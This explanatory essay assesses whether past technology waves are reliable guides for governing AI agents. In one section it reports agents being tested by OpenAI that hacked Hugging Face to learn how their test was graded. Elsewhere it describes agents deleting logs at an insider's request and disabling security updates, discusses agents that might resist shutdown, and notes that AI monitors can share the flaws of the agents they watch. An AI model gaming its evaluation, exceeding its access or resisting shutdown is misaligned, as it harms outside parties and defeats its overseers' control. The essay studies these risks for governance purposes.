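# How reliable are analogies to past technology waves for governing AI agents?

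## What the comparison claims and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write code and handle routine office work, and the people responsible for controlling them often look to earlier technologies for guidance. Businesses have adopted enterprise software, smartphones and cloud computing, so the methods they learned then may also work for agents.

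In July 2026 Tim Chase wrote in *Cloud sprawl taught organizations a lesson* that "AI sprawl is becoming the new cloud sprawl." Chase is a security chief at Orca Security, which sells cloud security, and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. Cloud sprawl happened when teams opened accounts and services with several cloud suppliers faster than anyone recorded them. Security staff lost track of what existed, who was responsible for it and whether it was secure. Chase sees AI models, agents and automated workflows accumulating in the same way. IBM makes the same comparison, calling agent sprawl the latest chapter in a history that includes unapproved software subscriptions.

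Chase's article makes three predictions. The first is that departments will adopt AI tools without going through procurement. The second is that the damage will come from systems nobody has listed, because an organisation cannot protect data if it does not know which systems can reach it. The third is that the remedies from the cloud years will work, namely listing every system, giving each one an owner, and applying least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Chase also concedes that earlier shifts took years while AI changes in months, and that agents act on systems whose access controls were designed for human users. A reader could accept the prediction about procurement and still doubt the one about remedies.

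### What an agent is

The definition of agentic AI that security staff are most likely to meet comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The document describes agentic AI as one or more agents that rely on an AI model, such as a large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT), to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Unlike ordinary language-model systems, agents work towards loosely specified goals, act on their own and make long-term plans. An agent combines the model with tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning process, and has permission to act on the organisation's systems. Some agents can also start sub-agents to do part of a job.

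A chatbot can tell an administrator how to patch a company's laptops, but the administrator has to install the patch. An automation script installs a named patch on a named list of machines, in the same order every time. An agent is given the goal and works out the steps. The agencies describe a scenario in which a malicious insider asks an agent with broad write access to the company's devices to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The script could not have failed in this way because it cannot read the request.

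Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, define an agent more mechanically, as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that change its surroundings, such as a command line or a browser. After each action, the result goes back to the model, which picks the next one. Their experiments show how hard it is to distinguish agents from other software by observing them from outside. They built 12 synthetic agents and "behavioural twins", which were the same programs connected to a service that is not AI. Two detection rules that looked only at a program's processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent. The tests ran on a single workstation, so they show that this confusion occurs but not how common it is.

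AI agents vary in how much they choose for themselves and how closely people supervise them. A coding assistant that asks before each command may run the same model as one that works unattended overnight, but the second is the better test of whether older governance methods apply to AI agents.

### What governing covers

Agents are governed at three levels. Within an organisation, governance means rules on which agents staff may use, what those agents may access and who is responsible for them. Chase's advice applies at this level.

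Technical standards are shared specifications, such as rules for how one program proves its identity to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked the industry how AI agents differ from other software agents and how existing identity standards might need to change. NIST was therefore treating how far existing standards apply to AI agents as an open question.

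Law is the third level. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) found only one government framework dedicated to agents, voluntary guidance that Singapore released in January 2026. It found none from the European Union or the United States, though general privacy law and AI principles apply to agents as they do to other AI.

Most uses of the cloud comparison concern the first level, a company's internal rules, and evidence that those rules carry over is not evidence about statutes. Even for internal rules, the six agencies give the comparison mixed support. They want organisations to handle agents within existing cyber security frameworks because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", but they also warn that governance mechanisms meant for human actors do not always work for autonomous agents.

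### The three earlier waves

Enterprise software means the large packages that companies began installing in the 1990s to run accounts, stock, orders and payroll from shared records. Management chose and paid for them, and installation took months or years, so the IT department knew they were there.

Smartphones came into workplaces mainly from the late 2000s, and employees had often bought the phones themselves. They wanted company email on them, and IT departments responded with software that could enforce a passcode or remotely wipe a lost phone.

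Cloud computing, which spread over the same years, lets a customer rent computing power, storage and applications over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance) describes a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain quickly and with little effort. One of the essential characteristics it lists is "on-demand self-service", which means that a customer, such as a marketing team with a company card, can set up a server without dealing with anyone at the supplier.

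Cloud accounts and personal phones thus fed shadow IT, technology that staff use for work without their organisation's approval or knowledge. Canale and Soulis find its causes well understood. Business units need tools faster than the central IT department can supply them, consumer products and cloud services made tools very easy to get, and the people who adopt them rarely mean harm. Organisations mostly adopted enterprise software from the top down, so "past technology waves" already covers different patterns of adoption.

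### Metaphor, analogy, reference class and base rate

People who compare AI agents to past technologies may be doing any of four things, which carry very different weight. Unapproved agents can serve as an example of each.

"Agent sprawl" is a metaphor. It takes a word for untidy cities, which was later used for cloud computing, and applies it to software. A metaphor implies that two unlike things have something in common. It doesn't commit its user to a forecast, but it can still influence opinion. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which catalogues 55 comparisons for AI, cites a 2011 experiment that described crime to participants as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned more towards law-and-order policies and those who read "virus" more towards public-health measures, though a majority of both groups preferred law and order.

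An analogy includes a claim that can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of the argument: a source case S resembles a target case T in known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T probably has Q or something like it. Here S is a cloud account that a team opened without approval, and T is an agent that a team starts without approval. The known resemblance is that staff can have either one running within minutes without asking. Q is that organisations lost track of their cloud accounts, so the conclusion is that they will probably lose track of their agents too.

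A reference class uses a set of past cases instead of a single source. The cases must be similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to serve as statistics. Canale and Soulis cite a study that followed 27 shadow systems after their discovery. Organisations phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest, with either the IT department or the business unit managing them. Those 27 systems could form a reference class for what happens to an unapproved agent once someone finds it, but not for how many agents go unfound, since the study included only systems that had been found.

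A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class. Suppose organisations had phased out 9 (an invented figure) of the 27 systems. The base rate would be one third, and someone who knew only that a newly found agent was unapproved would start from a one-in-three chance that the organisation will withdraw it. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this starting point the baseline prediction, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is particular to the case. He adds that the class must be properly chosen. Researchers have studied forecasting from such a class, which is also known as taking the outside view.

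The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, describes an analogy as "like a reference class but with lower standards", meaning that the cases can be few and the similarities weaker. Kokotajlo objects that people give loose comparisons the good reputation that reference classes earned in forecasting research. The sentence "we have seen this before with cloud" encourages that mistake because it sounds like a statistic but rests on one case.

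### Three questions and a test

People who compare agents with cloud computing may be trying to learn how fast agents will spread, what will go wrong, or which controls will work. A precedent such as shadow IT can be a good guide to one of these questions and a poor guide to another.

Shadow IT is a good guide to whether staff will adopt agents without permission. Canale and Soulis attribute it to a slow central department, tools that are easy to get, and employees who want to finish their work, and all three causes still exist. Early evidence on AI in general is consistent with this. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that they cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use.

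Shadow IT is a weaker guide to the speed of that adoption. Canale and Soulis argue that agents add a cause of growth that earlier tools lacked, because agents write scripts and set up automations, some of which are agents themselves. A cloud account does not normally open further accounts by itself. For illustration, if every ten such tools lead to three new ones in a month and the organisation retires two for every ten, the stock grows by a compounding 10% a month. Canale and Soulis have not measured the actual rates.

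The shadow IT precedent is even weaker for controls. The standard remedy is an inventory, which suits things that stay put, such as a cloud account with an owner and a monthly bill. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) contrasts older unofficial systems, which organisations could eventually list as technical assets, with AI use that consists of prompts, uploaded documents and features inside other products. Agents leave more traces than a conversation does, but a home-made one may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. Canale and Soulis's own detector caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. Chase writes that many organisations still struggle to say even what they have in the cloud.

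In this example, the surface likeness between cloud accounts and agents is the same for every question, but the answer changes depending on whether they share the relevant causes. **An analogy is reliable for a question if the new case shares the features that caused the outcome in the past case, regardless of surface likeness.** To apply this test, one asks why the past case came out as it did, whether the same causes are at work in the new case, and whether anything in the new case would block them.

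Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "has the same colour as" among swans is logically like "is the same length as" among line segments, yet nobody would infer from flocks of white swans that equal lines come in groups. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link, in the source case, between the known similarities and the feature one wants to predict. Pietsch argues in *A causal approach to analogy* that a predictive analogy holds when the differences between the two cases are causally irrelevant to the prediction. Researchers test drugs on mice on this basis. A mouse's fur and tail don't affect whether a drug that works in mice will work in people, but a difference in how the body breaks the drug down might.

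Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, argue that people who call AI the new printing press or the new electricity seldom say which property the comparison rests on, and that governance then targets the wrong one. They distinguish consequences of how a technology works from consequences that depended on people's choices. Printing presses were bound to produce identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also required vernacular translations and princes willing to protect reformers. Self-service is part of how cloud computing works, but the inventories that followed depended on suppliers who kept account records and companies that decided to ask for them. An analogy about controls therefore also needs counterparts for those suppliers and decisions.

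The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hesse's condition is too strict, since a strong statistical pattern can support an analogy by itself. Its example is Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed a dozen properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid, and he took the likeness as a reason to run the experiment. He was right, though he did not know the cause. The objection is fair where there are many past observations, but three technology waves provide very few.

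Causes are also harder to establish than similarities, and two security chiefs may disagree about why a given cloud policy worked. Pietsch adds that the same effect can come from a different cause. An analogy's conclusion may therefore be true even if the analogy fails the test. For example, inventories might work for agents because model suppliers come to register every agent that connects to them, but the evidence for that would have to come from experience with agents.

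## The case for treating agents as the next wave of business technology

People who treat AI agents as the next wave of business technology rely on two independent arguments. The first is that existing security practice covers agents, because they run on the same software, accounts and networks as everything else a company uses. The second is that institutions have time to adjust, because new technology changes organisations slowly.

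### Agents run on ordinary systems

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise companies to keep agents inside their existing security frameworks. They reason that an AI system is software running on hardware. Because it works over networks and exchanges data with other digital services, it faces many of the same threats as other IT. Companies can therefore use security principles they already know, such as managing identities and access, layering defences and monitoring continuously.

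In one of their scenarios, a company puts an agent in charge of purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, takes over the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The attack triggers no alert because the logs show a trusted account doing permitted things. The scenario is invented, but an auditor twenty years ago would have recognised most of the company's mistakes, including giving too much access, reviewing it only once and trusting a weak outside component.

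Microsoft similarly claims that agents expose permission problems companies already had. Suppose someone mistakenly shared a folder of salary records with the whole company in 2016, and nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. An agent that searches every file its user may open could find the folder the first time that user asks about pay. The agent would have broken no rule, and the fix is to correct the folder's permissions, which the company should have done anyway.

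Amazon advises companies to make the approved route the easiest one. An employee who can get an approved agent in minutes, with its logging and access limits already set, has less reason to go elsewhere. This advice does well on the causal test because it addresses the slowness of central IT departments, a cause of both unapproved cloud accounts and unapproved agents. It does little about agents that staff already run.

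Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services and tools for building and managing agents, so customers who follow their advice may well buy more from them. IBM and Orca Security have a similar interest. That interest doesn't make these companies wrong, and they see many customers' systems. The six government agencies, which have nothing to sell, also recommend building on existing practice.

The agencies heavily qualify this argument, however. They say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive task instead. Companies place no such limit on their other software, which runs payrolls and holds medical records. The limit suggests that agents differ from other IT in some way that matters to security. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure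 and defence, so some organisations already exceed the limit.

They are cautious for several reasons. Security tools for agents have gaps, and the relevant standards are immature. An agent may respond to the same prompt with different actions at different times, so a successful test is weaker evidence about the next run. Agents can act faster than people can monitor them. An agent told to keep a system running for as long as possible might disable security updates because they require restarts.

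The agencies doubt that rules made for people will always work for agents. They illustrate this with an agent that patches laptops and deletes firewall logs at an insider's request. Employers often give staff more access than they need, and rely on good sense and fear of dismissal to prevent misuse. A human technician might have asked why the insider wanted the logs deleted. The argument about controls is therefore stronger for rules that a computer enforces regardless of who makes the request, such as a database block on deleting records, than for rules that work because people understand them or fear the consequences of breaking them.

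### Why organisations may have time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, made the argument about pace in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to appear. They intend the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

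They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages:

- **Invention** is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** is the development of products that use those methods, such as an AI code editor.
- **Adoption** is the decision of a person, team or company to use a product.
- **Diffusion** is the wider social process through which adoption grows. It may require changes to company structures, social norms and laws.

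Progress at one stage is weak evidence of how fast the next will go, and each stage needs its own measure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs invention with benchmark scores and innovation with studies of how much a product helps professionals. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the later adaptation of organisations. Benchmark scores are therefore the wrong measure for a manager forecasting how soon the company will change.

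Obstacles slow progress at every stage. Moving from invention to innovation is hard because models can't reliably do everything they are capable of, a gap that Narayanan and Kapoor described in 2025 as a major barrier to useful agents. Developers also can't let a system learn freely from its mistakes where those mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each company.

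The delay after a product exists can be even longer. Electric power brought few measurable productivity gains for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Electrification alone did not make factories much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

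Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where errors do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a sepsis prediction tool that performed well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a sign that the doctor suspected an infection.

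They conclude from this that institutions will usually have time to respond. Organisations will not give a system consequential decisions until it has performed well on lesser ones, so a system that misreads instructions should fail early, while little is at stake. Careless companies will also lose ground to careful ones. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo led the market, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators can also act as problems appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

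In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to correct some misreadings. They wrote that "normal" does not mean predictable, because a technology's social effects come from how people use it. They noted that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 had been strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. They also distinguished deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what.

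The guide acknowledges one difference from earlier waves. In the 1990s, slow deployment gave people time to learn about the internet. A person might hear about it, wait for computer prices to fall and practise at a friend's house before paying for a connection. Suppliers now release new AI features to everyone at once, and each user has to decide immediately whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes diffusion only slightly faster, although it feels much faster.

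Agents can create security risks long before they improve productivity. A bank may take ten years to reorganise its work around agents, but an employee can connect one to the bank's email this afternoon, which immediately puts the bank's data at risk. The argument about pace is therefore good evidence that agents will not transform the bank within a year, but much weaker evidence that its security team has years to prepare.

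### Resilience as the policy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual but hard to foresee, so they recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that it relies on a single chokepoint and concentrates power, while resilience spreads defences across society. They first proposed resilience mainly against catastrophes, and the companion guide extends it to more diffuse harms.

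In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson tested this position in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which considers whether AI is normal. Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but thought the dangers unusual enough to justify restricting what AI companies may sell. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

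They reply that the early internet is a better precedent than nuclear weapons. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the leading systems within months. The nuclear analogy therefore fails the causal test, because AI lacks the feature that made the old policy workable. On the early internet, malicious programs called worms spread between computers and caused billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at installing fixes, rather than by restricting access to computers.

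A company can apply the same idea by assuming that some of its agents will go wrong and limiting the damage they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the argument about pace, also want to borrow existing control techniques, including least privilege, actions that people can reverse, and systems that stop in a safe state when they fail. They oppose having a person approve every action because, they argue, reviewers would end up approving everything without thought or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

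Two admissions in the reply weaken the precedent. Attackers can cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption, and the internet's own transition was painful, with 15-year-olds able for a time to bring down leading shopping sites. Resilience also needs many public bodies and companies to act together, which Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States federal government does badly.

The argument for gradual change is also in tension with itself, because the slow institutions it relies on are slow to defend themselves too. The companion guide mentions that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious cost. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling institutions a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change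 to set the pace.

### What they revised in 2026

The argument about pace has an explicit exception. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July 2026 conference talk, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In a separate note that year, Narayanan called software engineering the best guide so far. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet output has not exploded and software engineers have not disappeared. Narayanan thinks the balance could break if AI improved itself in a closed loop with too few points where people can intervene, and that regulating such loops makes more sense than limiting computing power.

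A larger revision came in September 2026, after agents had escaped their developers' control. In the best-known incident, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in an attempt to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that in their original essay they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers build and test AI, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

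The admission about testing damages the theory most. The companion guide had said that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that people therefore had less reason to worry about the speed of development. But OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company before any customer had bought them. Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed their view on control. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI did not seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthroughs, but in 2026 they call it an unsolved problem that needs research, better tools and changes within companies.

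They defend the rest of the framework, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That fits their expectation of gradual change with warnings along the way. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

Their account of the incident both supports and weakens the argument about controls. Existing techniques would have worked, but one of the world's leading AI developers did not apply them. Whether old controls will contain agents depends on organisations using them as well as on how well they work.

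### Whether the three waves followed one pattern

People who expect agents to repeat the past often describe four steps: staff start using a new technology without permission, an incident alarms management, the organisation introduces controls, and use becomes routine. This pattern reassures a company that has just found unapproved agents on its network, because it implies that trouble is a normal stage on the way to order. Some of the three earlier waves fit the pattern better than others.

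**Enterprise software** had almost no period of unapproved use. The German company SAP released R/3, the best-known package, in 1992, and many large companies installed it or a rival before 2000 to replace systems that could not handle dates after 1999. The typical failures were bad installations. In 1999 Hershey, the American confectionery maker, switched to new ordering and shipping systems shortly before Halloween and failed to deliver about $100 million worth of sweets.

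The strictest controls on these systems came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Because companies kept their accounts in enterprise software, auditors began checking who could do what inside it, for example whether one employee could both create a supplier and approve payments to that supplier. Large companies first had to comply for financial years ending in late 2004, twelve years after R/3 appeared.

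Smartphones fit the pattern more closely, though staff weren't the first to adopt them. From 1999 Research In Motion sold its BlackBerry email devices largely to employers, with server software that let IT departments manage them. Unapproved use began after Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and employees wanted to use their own phones for work.

No single famous breach forced companies to secure phones. Lost phones were an everyday worry, and Apple wanted business customers. In 2008 it added support for company email, including the ability to erase a lost phone remotely, and in 2010 it let companies manage iPhones through their own software. NIST published guidance on mobile phone security in 2008 and rewrote it in 2013 around centrally managed devices. Effective controls arrived fairly quickly because the few suppliers that controlled the operating systems chose to build them in.

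**Cloud computing** entered organisations through both management and individual teams. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and teams could sign up while their employers were still debating whether to use it. Controls developed steadily, without a disaster to prompt them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published guidance in 2009. In 2011, Amazon made its system for managing users' permissions generally available, and the United States government set up a programme to approve cloud services for federal use.

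The best-known breach came later, in a system the company had approved. In 2019 the American bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had obtained data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The bank had moved to Amazon's cloud openly, as a company-wide strategy. The intruder got in through a badly configured firewall and used an account role that had more access than it needed. Controls to limit such access had existed for eight years, but the bank had not applied them tightly enough.

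The last step, routine, is also less settled than the story suggests. In 2024 attackers used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data storage and analysis company. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, counted about 165 potentially exposed organisations. The breached accounts lacked a second login check, a basic precaution that had been available for years.

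The claim that unapproved use leads to incidents is thus the weakest part of the story. It fits many small losses that never made the news, but the famous failures at Hershey and Capital One happened inside systems that management had chosen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise ones that OpenAI was running on purpose. A company that focuses on finding unapproved agents, as the cloud-sprawl comparison encourages, could miss the more serious risk in the ones it has approved.

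Agents also enter organisations by several routes at once, each with its own precedent. Management buys some, employees install others, and suppliers add them to products a company already uses. For an agent that management buys to run purchasing, enterprise software is the better precedent, and it suggests watching the installation and the division of duties. For one that an employee installs at home and connects to work email, the smartphone fits better, provided that a supplier has the power and the motive to build in controls as Apple did.

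## The case that agents are a different kind of thing

The main argument against using enterprise software, smartphones and cloud services as precedents for AI agents is that those technologies mostly did what someone had set them up to do. On this view, the old controls worked because software was predictable and people made the decisions. An accounting system paid a supplier when a clerk with the right permission told it to, so a company could control payments by limiting what each clerk could do. An agent may itself decide whom to pay and when. A control that worked for software may therefore fail for agents, and anyone who wants to rely on it has to show that it still works.

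That conclusion is modest. It says who has to produce the evidence, and an old control might well pass.

The premises also need some qualification. Software was making decisions long before agents existed, as trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic risks, says the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology is difficult to sustain, since automated planning and learning from feedback have long histories. According to the study, the change is that one learned system can now work in more settings and people can connect it to tools more easily. The study also separates the model, which only generates outputs, from the permissions and infrastructure around it. How much an agent decides therefore depends partly on the company that sets it up. If an agent only drafts payments and a clerk approves them, the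 company still decides payments much as it did before.

### Who rejects the software comparison

The most practical version of this case comes from people who install these systems. Maguire (2026), in *AI isn't the next cloud. Don't let it outgrow IT*, lists five differences between agents and earlier technology. An agent acts on records and customers, while a website only publishes. It can bring up anything its user is technically able to open. It often arrives as an update to a product the company already owns, so nobody decides to adopt it. Its behaviour can drift after installation. It also changes which jobs exist, whereas a new sales database changed only how staff recorded a sale.

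Maguire founded an AI consultancy, so he stands to gain commercially if AI seems to need special attention, just as Chase, who compared AI sprawl to cloud sprawl, stands to gain if it seems familiar. Yet both want every agent listed and given a named owner. Maguire also wants approved platforms and a review by the IT department before an agent touches customers or core systems.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a legal version of the argument by examining the European Union's AI Act. The Act mainly regulates models and systems as separate items whose risks someone can identify and assign to a particular party. But an agent's risks depend on where it operates and which tools and permissions it has, so they can change when a customer connects it to a new database. The article concedes that this difficulty isn't unique to agents.

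*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI may change the economy slowly at first. It denies that this makes AI normal, because slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. The reply argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for thinking, while AI imitates thinking itself. It also objects that reasoning from continuity, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than those already seen. That is a fair objection to anyone who treats past technologies as an upper limit on change. It matters less to a company choosing controls for next year, and the reply grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

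Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, make the most sweeping claim, that policymakers are in an "analogy trap" in which each familiar category brings its own laws and overlooks certain problems. Treating AI as an online platform gives individuals rights, such as the right to contest a decision, but neglects effects on public debate. Treating it as critical infrastructure leads to safety tests before release, which assume that someone can specify the risks in advance. They see the same confusion over cryptocurrencies, which American authorities treat as property for tax and as commodities or securities in other contexts.

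They propose instead treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. They mean that these systems influence events much as institutions do, without claiming that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants and decide who gets a loan. But in those cases, a company chose the system, gave it a purpose and could withdraw it. Calling the system an actor could draw attention away from that company.

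### The employee

Companies that no longer think of an agent as software often think of it as staff. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers, then withdrew some of their "rights" after a backlash (Fortune, 2026). Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% said they already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed agents on its organisation or work charts.

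The employee analogy suggests giving an agent a manager and narrow duties, checking its work, and widening its authority as it proves reliable. Unlike the comparison to software, it captures an agent's ability to take a general instruction in ordinary language and work out how to carry it out.

The analogy between agents and employees fails when something goes wrong. Victims can sue an employee and employers can dismiss one, and these risks deter most people from serious misconduct. An agent has no savings, career or reputation to lose. A company can switch it off, but the same model may be running in thousands of other places.

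Employment law has a similar gap. Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, a rule known as *respondeat superior*. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) argues that this rule applies only if the employer controls the worker and the worker is a legal agent. An AI agent's independence weakens that control, and software without legal personhood cannot be a legal agent. A company might then take the profits from an AI agent and blame the agent's independence for any damage.

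Other employment rules transfer more easily. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes negligent hiring (choosing someone likely to cause harm) and negligent supervision. Both are based on the employer's own carelessness. A court could ask whether a company had tested an agent before using it, and would not first have to settle what kind of thing an agent is.

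There is also some evidence that the analogy changes how people behave. Wiles and her colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. They told one group that an unnamed AI tool had written the documents, another that a colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Across 813 reliable responses, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", those who reviewed Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who reviewed the unnamed tool's, and relied more on other people to check it again.

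BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises the study more boldly, saying that managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought of the AI as an employee. It leaves out the weak overall result. An effect in one subgroup justifies further research but is a poor basis for company policy. The employee analogy implies that agents need supervision, but if the effect holds up, the analogy also makes supervisors less careful. One manager told the researchers that when an agent named Kevin goes wrong, colleagues ask why Kevin made the mistake, which overlooks who deployed it.

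### The legal agent

Agency law covers more than employment. It applies when one party, the principal, authorises another to act on its behalf and under its control, as a client authorises a lawyer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to AI, together with the principal-agent problem from economics, in which the person doing a job often has different aims from the person who wants it done and knows more about how the work is going.

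Kolt gives the example of a user who provides $100,000 and asks an AI agent to turn it into $1 million within months by trading on an online retail platform. The instruction doesn't say which platform the agent may use, what it may sell or how it may win customers. Agency law requires an agent to interpret such instructions as the principal would reasonably want, stay within its authority and sometimes ask for clarification. The agent must also disclose important facts and put the principal's interests ahead of its own. It may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. A company would want an AI agent to follow nearly all of these rules.

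The difficulty is getting it to. Principals usually keep human agents in line through incentives, monitoring and penalties, and Kolt finds a problem with each:

- **Incentives.** Commission gives a salesperson a reason to share the employer's aims, but an AI agent has no use for the money. Designing one to value money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many AI failures also come from incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy, and better incentives don't cure that.
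- **Monitoring.** Agents can work faster and in greater numbers than people can watch. Other AI systems could keep up with them, but those systems may fail in the same ways.
- **Penalties.** Fines, prison and disgrace mean nothing to software. Ending the relationship works only if the principal can afford to stop the agent and the agent doesn't resist.

Even the duty to disclose is hard to apply to AI agents, because it covers what an agent knows or should know, and researchers have not settled how to determine what an AI model "knows". Kolt wrote in early 2025 that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests was limited but growing. Agents with interests would in principle be easier to deter, but they would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

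Kolt concludes that governing agents needs new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability. Legal scholars disagree about how far the law should treat an agent as separate from its owner. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that people deploy agents through a special kind of company, an "A-corp", whose owners would have limited liability. It argues that the law needs a way to identify which agent acted and who is behind it, and that limited liability would encourage owners to register instead of releasing anonymous agents. It adds that existing law can still hold owners liable in some cases, and that legislators could remove the protection if it worked badly. Both positions are predictions about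 how companies would respond.

Work on delegation rights borrows only one idea from agency law, that a representative may do what the person they represent may do. The immediate question is whether an AI agent may use a website on its user's behalf. Amazon and other platforms restrict automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, the preliminary injunction points towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform.

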